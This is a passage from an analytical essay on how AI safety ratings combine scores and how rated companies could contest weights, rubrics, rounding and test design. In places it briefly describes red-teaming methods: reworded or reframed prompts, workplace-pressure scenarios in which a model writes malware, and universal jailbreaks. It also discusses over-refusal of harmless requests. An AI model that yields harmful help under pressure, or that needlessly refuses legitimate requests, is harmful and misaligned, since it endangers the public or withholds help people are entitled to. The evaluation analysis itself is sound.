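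The dean could standardise the marks so that all three vary equally. But if people who teach well also tend to do their administrative work well, with a correlation of 0.7, the imbalance reverses. Teaching and administration then have an influence of 0.66 each and publications only 0.23. A researcher could reasonably complain that the formula looks neutral but gives teaching almost three times as much influence as research.

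In the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income, life expectancy had a weight of 33 per cent and school enrolment 11 per cent. But both had an influence of about 0.8, because countries that do well on one usually do well on the other, so objecting to those weights would have been almost pointless. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, by contrast, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but only about 9 per cent of the total influence. A university with excellent staffing therefore had grounds to object that the ratio counted for less than its stated weight.

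A rater can't always fix a mismatch between the declared importance of indicators and their actual influence by changing the weights. For most of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, no set of non-negative weights would have given the indicators their declared importance. But mismatches are not inevitable. The three parts of the 2010 Human Development Index had equal weights and nearly equal influence.

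SaferAI's ratings do fairly well on this test. Stelling and colleagues weight four dimensions at 25 per cent each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Across the twelve companies, the squared correlation between a dimension and the average of all four is 0.67 for identification, 0.60 for analysis, 0.79 for treatment and 0.70 for governance. These figures are rough with only twelve companies, but every dimension has a real influence on the average.

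### Recalculating a score under other choices

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a score under other defensible choices to see how much it changes. The OECD handbook demonstrates it on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling.

1. The analyst lists every choice that a competent rater might have made differently. For this index there are six: how to fill in missing data, how to normalise, which indicator to leave out (if any), which aggregation rule to use, which method of weighting to use, and which of 20 experts to ask for weights.
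2. Each option gets a probability. With eight indicators, for instance, there is one chance in nine that all of them stay in, and one chance in nine for leaving out each of them.
3. A computer picks one option for every choice at random and recalculates all the scores and ranks. It does this many times.
4. The analyst collects the results, so that each country has a range of ranks in place of a single one. The average number of places that countries move from the published ranking sums up how unstable the whole table is.
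5. To find out which choice matters most, the analyst fixes one of them (say, the arithmetic mean), averages the results over all the others, and repeats this for each alternative. If those averages differ a lot, the choice matters. Dividing their variance by the total variance gives the share of the uncertainty that settling this one choice would remove.

The fifth step takes the measure that Paruolo and colleagues apply to indicators and applies it to choices of method. This step is the most useful to a challenger. If a company learns that the choice of formula causes most of the movement in its rank, and the weights very little, it can focus its complaint on the formula.

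A country's rank in the Technology Achievement Index can depend heavily on the formula used to combine the indicators. With equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks 5th out of 23 countries under the arithmetic mean, 16th under the geometric mean, and 9th under a method that compares countries in pairs. Korea had four times as many patents as Finland, but its value on the internet indicator was 4.8, against Finland's 200.2. Under the arithmetic mean, its patents compensated for the low internet value.

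Some newer indices test how much their results depend on their own weights and formulas. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, found that its results for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the table, depend on the weights, the structure and the formula. It maintains that this should not be seen as a weakness of the index, but that does not help a country whose result depends on these choices. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems might be sentient, quotes the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that indices without such analysis can be "constructed to tell any story". Changing its two largest weights by five percentage points moved at most two jurisdictions to another tier. An extreme redistribution of the weights moved ten, although the old and new rankings had a correlation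 of 0.957, where 1 means an identical order. Raters like to report such correlations, but a rated party cares about its own tier, which can change even when the correlation is close to 1.

Readers can check by hand whether different weights could reverse the order of two parties. If one party beats another on every indicator, it stays ahead under any positive weights and under all three formulas above. If each beats the other on something, some set of weights will reverse their order. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, tested how well AI models run a simulated clothes shop, and combined profit, reliability and attendance with weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. They report that the ranking is stable under alternative weightings. Their published marks explain why, because all seven models have full marks for attendance, and the order on profit and reliability is the same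 for every pair but one. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth and sixth place, can swap, so the developers of the other five cannot improve their rank by disputing the weights.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and four equal weights

The ranking at the top of SaferAI's own table is less settled. On identification, analysis, treatment and governance, in that order, Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. Further down, Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 11. In each pair, neither company leads on all four dimensions, so their order depends on how the scores are combined.

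| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights (SaferAI's method) | 34.25 | 33.25 | 21.25 | 20.25 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 32.4 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Worst dimension | 21 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| Arithmetic mean, governance at 15 per cent | 32.3 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, treatment at 40 per cent | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 |

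In the last two rows, the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point under SaferAI's method, and OpenAI leads under both of the other formulas. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two rated parties that comes from a change of method, with the facts the same. The size of Anthropic's lead under any weights is easy to write down:

lead = 14 × governance + 3 × treatment − 6 × identification − 7 × analysis

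Here each word stands for the weight of that dimension. With every weight at 25 per cent, the lead is one point. The lead disappears if governance falls below about 19 per cent and the other three weights stay equal to one another. Moving five percentage points from governance to identification and another five from treatment to analysis is enough to put OpenAI half a point ahead. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is a little more robust, lasting until treatment exceeds about 34 per cent, again with the other three equal.

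A 15 per cent weight for governance is open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that governance commitments describe committees and job titles, while the other three dimensions deal with the dangers themselves. Anthropic could reply that a company under commercial pressure will abandon its other commitments unless somebody inside has the power to enforce them, which is close to SaferAI's own reason for including governance. Both arguments are reasonable, and calculation can't settle which is right. Equal weights are also a judgement about importance, as the OECD handbook points out.

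The arithmetic can show how much depends on the choice of weights. Anthropic and OpenAI score so closely that readers can infer little about either company from Anthropic's first place. Other findings hold whatever the weights. OpenAI beats nine of the other eleven companies on every dimension, and Anthropic beats G42 on every dimension, so no weights can put any company except Anthropic or OpenAI first. A weighted mean also never exceeds its highest component, and the highest dimension score in the table is Anthropic's 49. No weights could therefore bring any company to 50 per cent, so the companies can't blame SaferAI's weights for the low scores.

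These comparisons vary the weights and formulas but take the dimension scores as given. Those scores rest on people's judgements of what each framework says, and a different judgement can matter just as much. If SaferAI had given Anthropic 45 for governance instead of 49, the two companies would have tied at 33.25 with no change to the weights. The published scores are also rounded to whole points. OpenAI's lead under the geometric mean is about 0.7, and it would vanish if most of the rounding favoured OpenAI. SaferAI has the unrounded figures and could easily check this.

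### The Systemic Risk Index

Readers of SaferAI's ratings have to do such recalculations themselves. Emmerson and colleagues built some of them into the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, whose dashboard lets users change the aggregation rule and the weight of a model's capabilities.

The test items come from public benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models on them, so results on the original wording don't count. The team instead gives the model each item in four altered forms. One rewords it, one switches its tone between formal and casual, one reframes the request, for example by asking how someone would do the task, and one asks the model to reconsider its first answer. A fifth version places the request in an invented workplace, with documents, a role for the model and some pressure to get the job done.

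With the control set to average, the four altered forms together count for half of the score and the workplace scenario for the other half. With it set to worst case, each item gets its lowest mark from any of the five versions, and the score is the average of those marks. If a model safely refuses a request for malware in all four altered forms but writes the malware in the workplace scenario, that item earns 50 out of 100 under the average rule and 0 under the worst-case rule. The company grades on the dashboard's front page match the worst-case setting.

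Every model scores lower under worst case, by between 14 and 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 falls least, from 87.9 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct falls most, from 72.4 to 35.8. Some fall is expected, because the lowest of several marks can't be higher than their average, but a larger fall means a model's behaviour depends more on how someone asks. Under the average rule, Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash score within about a tenth of a point of one another, even though Llama is far easier to persuade. Under worst case, Gemma scores 50.3, Qwen 49.3 and Llama 35.8.

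The order of the models changes much less than their scores. The top three and the bottom five are the same under both rules. A developer in the middle of the table that contests the worst-case rule might gain 20 points and a better letter grade, but would usually move up no more than a place or two.

Companies could fairly object that one faulty version of a question can decide an item's score under the worst-case rule, because the lowest of the five marks replaces the other four. A human reviewer who did not know how the models had answered compared 96 altered items with their originals and found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm. For the manipulation items, the figure was only 67 per cent. Averaging the marks would reduce the effect of a faulty version.

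The dashboard doesn't let users change the weights of the four risks. The published company scores match a plain average, with each risk counting for a quarter. The loss-of-control quarter rests on a single benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. Eleven tests share the manipulation quarter, so each counts for little more than 2 per cent of the total. An objector could say that no single set of multiple-choice questions should determine a quarter of a safety score. Changing the weights could reorder only the middle of the table, because Anthropic has the best score on all four risks and Mistral the worst.

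The capability control works differently. Where s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and w is the weight that the user chooses, the dashboard calculates:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and incapability. A less capable model can do less harm, so the formula gives it a higher score. In an invented example, model A has a safety score of 73 and a capability of 60, while model B has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 30. At w = 0, A leads by 73 to 60. The order changes at about w = 0.26, and at w = 0.5, B leads by about 65 to 54. At w = 1 the safety tests don't count, and the least capable model ranks first.

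Most of the 21 people in the dashboard survey were comfortable with the controls. Seventeen said they could tell whether they were looking at an average or a worst case, and 16 said they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking. Twelve said the dashboard makes clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe, but only ten felt sure what the score leaves out. These answers don't show that anyone could use the controls to spot a bad argument.

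### Who should set the weights

Controls like these give every reader the kind of what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for people who face automated decisions. A company that thinks the worst-case rule is unfair to it can show the rule's effect in seconds, without asking the rater for anything. A journalist can check whether a story about the rankings would still hold under a different setting. Fifteen of the 21 people in the survey said the dashboard encouraged them to examine how reasonable alternative settings could change the ranking.

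The risk is that everyone will choose the setting that suits them. Meta's marketing staff could quote the average for Llama 3.1 8B, which puts it level with Gemma and Qwen, while Meta's competitors could quote the worst case, and both would be quoting the index accurately. If this became common, readers might decide the score is meaningless, which would benefit the companies with the worst results.

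Adjustable weights carry a real danger, but the data limit the rankings they can produce. Ten of the twelve companies SaferAI rates can't rank first under any weights, and Mistral stays last in the Systemic Risk Index however the four risks are weighted. The weights therefore mostly let people dispute close calls, where disagreement is reasonable. The capability control is more worrying because a user can set it so that capability almost completely outweighs the safety results.

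A more serious problem is that moving a control changes the score only on that user's screen, while the published grade, which newspapers print, stays the same. A rater could even deflect complaints by telling an unhappy company to set the weights itself. A challenge should bring a reasoned answer and, if it is right, a changed score. The controls can supply evidence for a challenge, but they don't oblige the rater to answer it or correct the score.

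They work best alongside a default that the rater is willing to defend. The rater should choose the default before seeing the results, publish its reasons and name the alternatives it considers defensible. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed test of how well people can control robots and other AI agents with bodies, recommends trying at least three sets of weights and flagging any rank reversals. A rater can also publish how often each close result holds across different weightings. If every possible split of the weight among SaferAI's four dimensions is equally likely, Anthropic leads OpenAI in about 57 per cent of them, and Meta leads Google DeepMind in about 70 per cent. Many of those splits are unreasonable, so it would be better to count only the ones the rater thinks reasonable. But publishing even the percentage for all splits is more honest than publishing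 only the rank.

### Doing without a single number

A rater can also drop the total, or keep it from hiding failures, for example by setting minimum requirements that strength elsewhere cannot offset. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which can have a good overall accuracy rate and still drop minus signs. Under the proposal, the software must stay within a separate limit for each critical type of error, whatever its total.

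Minimum requirements replace the dispute over weights with one over thresholds. If SaferAI required at least 20 per cent on every dimension, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass. At 25 per cent only OpenAI would pass, and at 30 per cent no company would. A company can still call the threshold arbitrary, but it knows exactly what it has to improve. Lonkar insists that people fix the limits before they look at the test results, which stops a rater from setting them just below a favourite's scores.

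Showing that a model meets a minimum also takes more evidence than people expect, because a run of clean results doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a model passes 100 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the model would need to pass 299 tests in a row. A company that fails such a requirement may have done nothing wrong, and its best reply is to ask for more tests.

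Another alternative uses the order of the parties on each indicator but ignores the size of the gaps between them. The pairwise method that put South Korea 9th compares two parties at a time and gives each indicator's weight to the one that scores higher on it. Anthropic and OpenAI each win two of SaferAI's four dimensions, so they tie. Meta beats Google DeepMind on three of the four. Weights then represent importance, as most people assume they do, and a very high score on one indicator can't make up for a weakness on another. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the comparisons can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

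NIST, the American standards agency, has planned an instrument called CoRIx to measure how well an AI system keeps working as people expect in a variety of real settings. The agency's slides describe the output as a tree, and "not a single real-valued score". The top level contains broad characteristics such as safety, fairness and reliability. The next level gives the results for each characteristic from model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and field testing with ordinary users. The level below that contains the answers that users and trained annotators gave to individual questions. Evaluators choose how each point in the tree summarises the points beneath it, for example with an average, a written summary or a chart.

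In the slides' example, three users and two annotators answer questions about a system, and the evaluators convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. The average is 0.454 for field testing and 0.838 for red teaming. For fairness, the evaluators take the higher of the two, which amounts to the worst-case rule if a high figure means more risk. They show fairness side by side with the other three characteristics and don't combine the four.

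This design still uses averages and weights, and a developer could still dispute the choice of the maximum for fairness, but it could now identify the exact step it disputes. Readers can also locate errors in the example. For the first field-testing question, the two annotators answer 4 and 3, but the point above them reads 4.5, which no average of 4 and 3 can produce. This does no harm in made-up figures on a slide. In a real evaluation, a developer could point to exactly where the calculation went wrong. It could also see that this error did not change the result, because fairness takes the higher figure.

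## Expert grades and published rubrics

To score a developer's conduct, people read documents and mark what they find, and a formula then combines the marks. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI organise the marking in nearly opposite ways. The institute gives senior experts a large file of evidence and lets them decide how much each item matters. SaferAI divides a company's safety framework into 65 narrow questions and publishes its answer to each, with reasons. The two methods give a company quite different ways to contest its score.

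### How the AI Safety Index panel grades

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and arranged it in grading sheets, one set for each of the six areas. They defined each of the 37 indicators, explained why it matters and filled in a column for each company. For example, the entries on bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses) show that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards generally, while xAI excludes the behaviour of its models from its scheme. Every reviewer received all the sheets, and the institute published them as an appendix.

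The reviewers then gave each company one letter per area, grading only the areas within their expertise. The sheets describe each letter. In risk assessment, a B requires robust testing with limited outside review, and a D means fragmented testing with no outside review. A company with robust testing and no outside review fits neither description, so the reviewer has to decide which part matters more. The institute deliberately left such decisions to the reviewers and set no weights for the indicators within an area. It averaged the grades within each area, then across the six areas, and kept the individual grades confidential.

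Outsiders can check the evidence, and doing so turns up mistakes. Stanford's HELM Safety, a benchmark in the current harms area, consists of five tests. The sheet lists scores of 0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75 for Google DeepMind's model, which average 0.70, but it gives the average as 0.87. That figure is right only if the zero, on a test of social bias, is a missing result. On a second Stanford benchmark, the same model's average is listed as 0.77, but its four category scores all lie between 0.81 and 0.85, so the average can't be below 0.81.

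Google DeepMind could prove the second mistake without any inside information. But it couldn't show that the mistake affected its C for current harms, because nobody outside the panel knows whether any reviewer relied on that figure. Outsiders can't trace the grade because the institute doesn't publish the letters it averages. The averaging itself is easy, so this failure doesn't fit the argument from complexity, which is about calculations that are hard to trace.

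### Recalculating the published scores

The institute does publish a letter for each company in each area, along with the numbers that the letters stand for. Anthropic has a C+, two B-s, a D+, a B and a B+, so an outsider can try the sum:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The same calculation comes out too low for every company.

| Company | Average of the six published letters | Upper limit if the letters were rounded down | Published score |
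|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.45 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.27 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Alibaba also change places, with Alibaba fifth and Z.ai sixth by letter grade but the reverse in the published scores. Rankings also changed in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. All eight published scores were higher than those calculated from the letter grades. xAI ranked above Z.ai in the published scores, 1.17 to 1.12, but below it in the calculated ones, 0.88 to 0.95.

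Seventeen differences in the same direction are very unlikely to be chance. The best explanation is that the institute rounds each area score down to the nearest letter but uses the unrounded score in the overall average. This is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. The overall grades follow the same pattern. In December, Alibaba's 0.98 earned a D-, although a D is worth 1.0. All nine July scores fall within the range that rounding down allows. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, Z.ai could have scored at most about 0.82 and Meta at most about 1.26, but both scored higher.

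OpenAI's letter grade depends on the rounding rule. Its score of 2.28 is a C in the July scorecard but a C+ in the results chapter of the same report. Rounding to the nearest letter grade would give a C+.

Rounding down hides the most at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers every score from zero to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. Its published score of 0.33 means that its six area scores add up to about 1.98. The D- accounts for less than 1.0 of that and each F for less than 0.7, so at least two of the areas marked F must have scores above zero. If the inference about rounding is right, some reviewers must have given Mistral better than an F in those areas.

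Z.ai and Alibaba have the same letter in five of the six areas. In the sixth, governance, Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's overall lead of 0.01 therefore depends on decimals that the letters don't show. If three reviewers graded an area and one of them had marked Z.ai a single step lower, usually 0.3 of a point, its area score would fall by 0.1 and its overall score by about 0.017, to 0.86, putting it behind Alibaba. The same change would turn Google DeepMind's C into a C-. The December edition required at least three reviewers for each area, but the July account of the method doesn't repeat that condition, and neither edition gives the number of people who graded each area.

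The institute says its governance reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute found a documented case of retaliation at Alibaba, yet Alibaba got the better letter grade. That may be justified, since the area covers much more than retaliation. But Z.ai can't tell from the comments which reviewers counted its lack of disclosure against it, or how heavily.

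### SaferAI's rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. Stelling and colleagues score every criterion at one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 25 if the framework partly addresses the practice with limited information, and 50 if it addresses the practice moderately but leaves important gaps. Most criteria come with a checklist, and vague promises such as "we may consider" earn less than firm ones.

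One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment for all twelve companies, and a second scored governance. Two others then checked every mark for sound reasoning and consistency across companies. The published reasons and suggested improvements for the 780 marks total more than 100,000 words, or about 8,000 per company. Someone at a company could read its portion in under an hour.

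The weights are public too, so a company can work out what an objection is worth before making it. One criterion asks whether the company says, at least in words, how much risk it will accept. It counts for a third of its group, which makes up 80 per cent of the marks for risk tolerance. Those make up 35 per cent of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

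Meta got 75 because it names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind got 10 because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It could argue that its detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities imply a tolerance, and ask for 50. A grade of 50 would raise its total by about 0.9 points and almost close the one-point gap to Meta.

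Outsiders can also find inconsistencies and trace them to their source. On risk analysis, Meta scores 27 per cent in the main results and 30 in the appendix, while Google DeepMind scores 21 and 18. Each discrepancy comes from the mark on a single criterion. Meta gets 50 in the written results and 75 in the appendix for its commitment to stop development if its safeguards fall short. That criterion makes up 13 per cent of the risk analysis score, so the 25-point difference accounts for the three points. Google DeepMind gets 50 in the written results and 25 in the appendix on whether it shows that its safeguards keep risk below the level it accepts.

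The team probably revised some marks and updated them in only one of the two places. Meta leads either way, 21 to 20 in the main table and 22 to 20 in the appendix. Only SaferAI can say which marks it stands by, but either company could write to it and name the exact mark it disputes. Google DeepMind can't dispute its C for current harms in the same way.

### Should experts have discretion?

Experts who grade without a fixed rubric can notice things that a checklist misses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn a high mark for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The rubric also doesn't check whether companies follow their frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok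 4 model without the usual safety documentation.

The institute's panel could take conduct into account. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The panel also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

But part of the panel's advantage comes from its wider remit, and SaferAI could add criteria on conduct to its rubric. The institute's reviewers had no sheets on safety incidents or military work until it added indicators for them in July 2026. Reviewers' discretion helps most with conduct that nobody thought to list. It also makes a score harder to game, since a company that knows the 65 criteria can write a sentence to satisfy each one. Stelling and colleagues accept that public assessment may encourage companies to make commitments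 mainly for show.

The institute admits that giving reviewers discretion makes grades less consistent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI had agreed to deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints". But according to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Anthropic could reasonably complain that the panel held it to a stricter standard than its competitors. Reviewers might answer that they considered military work for every company but mentioned it only for Anthropic. Neither side can prove its case from the published material.

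Without fixed weights, grades depend partly on who the reviewers are. Between December and July, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. In that time, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from a promise to pause development had undermined frameworks across the industry. Perhaps the new framework is better in other respects, or perhaps the new panel was more generous. A company whose grade changes this way would want to know which explanation is right.

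The usual argument for confidential grades is that they let reviewers be candid. Academics who study AI may depend on companies for access to models, and their students may want jobs there. Giving a particular company a D under their own names could put both at risk. Some of the reviewers do speak bluntly in public, though. On the Future of Life Institute's website, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Condemning an industry is probably easier than failing one company in it, so the argument has some force.

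Protecting reviewers doesn't justify hiding as much as the Future of Life Institute does. The institute could publish the grades without the names, for example by reporting that Z.ai's governance score came from two Fs and a D. If that would let readers guess who gave which grade, it could publish the highest and lowest grades in each area, or at least the unrounded averages. Readers could then see whether a panel agreed or was split, and could redo the final sum. Reviewers would lose very little protection. The institute says in its summary that it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, which is a good reason to give them something specific to answer.

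The main advantage of a rubric is that a company can contest one judgement without contesting the whole score. This is harder for the rater, which must defend 780 decisions, but mistakes are easier to find and fix. A company that disputes a C from an expert panel, by contrast, has to argue against an overall impression.

Rubric scores can also look more precise than they are. Scores of 21 and 20 seem to separate two companies by one point in a hundred, but SaferAI's scorers could change a mark only in steps of 10 to 25 points. One step on the commitment to stop development shifts the total by about 0.8. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. The method would better support a rating of "about 20 per cent" for both companies.

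The rubric also doesn't show how much its scorers disagreed. They discussed the marks until disagreements were minimal, and SaferAI published the marks they settled on. Two researchers who began at 25 and 75 and compromised on 50 would produce the same published mark as two who both began at 50. If SaferAI published the first scorer's marks beside the final ones, a company could see which of its 65 marks had been hard to decide, and those are the ones most worth contesting.

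On balance, keeping the grades confidential does the institute more harm than giving its reviewers discretion. A panel can use its own judgment and still publish each grade with a reason. SaferAI's method is better for judging documents, because quotations can settle many disputes about them. When the question is how companies behave, letting experts weigh things nobody listed in advance is probably worth some inconsistency.

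### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Meta well behind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that rates how companies work to avert catastrophic risks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, according to Stelling and colleagues. They attribute the difference to what each rater assesses. SaferAI considers only frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also count things like published safety research and the documentation of individual models.

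If that were the whole explanation, the raters would be scoring different things and none of them would be wrong. Google DeepMind couldn't demand that SaferAI correct its score to reflect the company's research, but it could object when a journalist presents the score as a verdict on the company's overall safety.

But the institute also grades frameworks separately, using SaferAI's indicators, and there too it places Google DeepMind higher, with C+ against D+ in December and C against C- in July. Both raters assessed the same kind of document, so a difference in scope can't explain their disagreement.

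The raters seem to agree on most of the facts. Reviewers on the institute's panel praised Meta's threat modelling, and SaferAI gave Meta its highest mark for risk modelling. Both credited Google DeepMind for tying its safeguards to a published scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. The raters more likely disagree about how much each point should count. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, so a reviewer who gave that dimension enough extra weight would put Google DeepMind first.

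SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 for having a Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks and advises the company's leaders. This was the highest mark of any company on that criterion, though SaferAI noted that the leadership can make decisions without the group. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove the leadership's power to override the group. Both knew that the leadership had the final say, but SaferAI was grading whether the group existed, while the institute's reviewers were concerned about its lack of power, so OpenAI could not settle the difference by sending either of them more evidence.

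Some apparent disagreements are about facts, and many of those arise because raters read different versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, while the institute's July panel had version 3, which lacks the promise to pause, and each was right about the version it read. One of the institute's reviewers complained that Meta's framework doesn't disclose its thresholds, but SaferAI had given Meta one of the top marks for describing its thresholds in words. Meta updated its framework between the two reviews, so these raters may also have read different versions. If they didn't, one of them misread the document, and Meta could settle the matter by pointing to the relevant page.

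SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the institute's panel worked partly from SaferAI's evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would be.

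## Scores built from tests: hidden questions, automated graders and changing versions

A company can dispute a mark from SaferAI by quoting its own safety framework, but it has no such document to cite when its model does badly on a test. The evidence is the model's answers to someone else's questions, and some raters don't disclose the questions, the answers or the marks.

### From a question to a score

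Suppose a rater wants to know whether Northmere's chatbot would help a burglar. Someone writes a prompt in which a user asks how to disable a common make of house alarm. The rater sends the prompt to the chatbot and stores the response. A grader, either a person or another AI model, marks the response safe or unsafe. The rater does this for 100 prompts, finds 95 safe responses, and averages the score of 95 with the results of other tests.

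Northmere could object at every step. It might say the prompt is a bad test because locksmiths and worried homeowners ask the same thing. Raters check their prompts less than one might hope. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks with companies and academics, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of the benchmark's prompts for realism. That is at most 750 prompts, and the benchmark has 24,000 in English alone.

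A chatbot's answers depend on how the rater asks and can vary from one attempt to the next. Companies also often add hidden instructions or a filter to the version they sell. If the rater tested Northmere's model without these additions, the company could fairly say that none of its customers use that version.

The marking rules can also be wrong. Under AILuminate's rules, medical, legal or financial advice is unsafe unless it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is sound. Graders ignore whether the advice is true, so bad advice with a disclaimer doesn't count against a model.

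Even if every response is marked correctly, 100 prompts are only a sample of what people might ask. With 95 safe responses out of 100, the true rate could be from about 89 to 98 per cent. Northmere could argue that the test can't distinguish it from a rival that scored 97.

### What a developer could attack in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis builds its Safety Index from five evaluations. Four are its own versions of public ones, and it wrote the fifth to see whether a model's refusals hold up against common tricks. The harmless requests are on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and refusals of harmful requests count for more. If the index uses an ordinary weighted average, the formula is:

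score = w × harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × harmless requests answered

where w is more than one half.

A developer could contest the value of w, the weight given to refusing harmful requests. Suppose model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85 per cent and answers 92 per cent. With w at 0.6, B leads by 87.8 to 85. With w at 0.7, A leads by 87.5 to 87.1. A's maker could argue that nobody can take back a weapons recipe, and B's maker could argue that refusing to help worried parents also does harm. Scale AI's *Fortress*, one of the index's sources, avoids choosing a weight. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, ranks models by how much dangerous help they give, and lists the rate of needless refusals separately.

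For the index, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, including any filters there. It runs open-weight models, which their makers publish for anyone to download and run, on its own machines without the separate programs, called safety classifiers, that screen requests and responses. This is meant to simulate a determined wrongdoer, who would be unlikely to install such programs.

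The maker of an open-weight model could object that the index compares its model alone with other companies' complete systems. Ghosh and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, advising anyone who uses an open model to use the entire system, including its filters. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o knew about as much about dangerous chemistry as o1, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The paper judged o1 safe enough when accessed through OpenAI's service, provided that nobody steals the model.

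Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without their filters, which is the right way to find out what a criminal could do with them. But it offers the index to people choosing a model to use, who would normally keep the filter on. A second score for open-weight models with their recommended filters would answer this objection. The company does publish a separate ranking of open-weight models, which at least compares them only with each other.

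The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, self-harm and hacking. This protects Artificial Analysis from many complaints, since no developer will argue that its model should help people make nerve gas. The company says these harms have no legitimate use, but that is harder to defend for hacking, because security staff attack their own employers' systems to find weaknesses. Sexual images made without the subject's consent are also widely condemned, but Artificial Analysis has left them for a later version, so developers get no credit yet for blocking them.

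A competitor might ask who chose the harms, because NVIDIA and Microsoft, which wrote the underlying list of risks, both make AI models, as do several of the list's other supporters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not support the list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA expects to buy one of the supporters, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. These interests are a reason to check what the list leaves out, but they don't make anything on it wrong. Other raters have similar ties. Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, but it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA.

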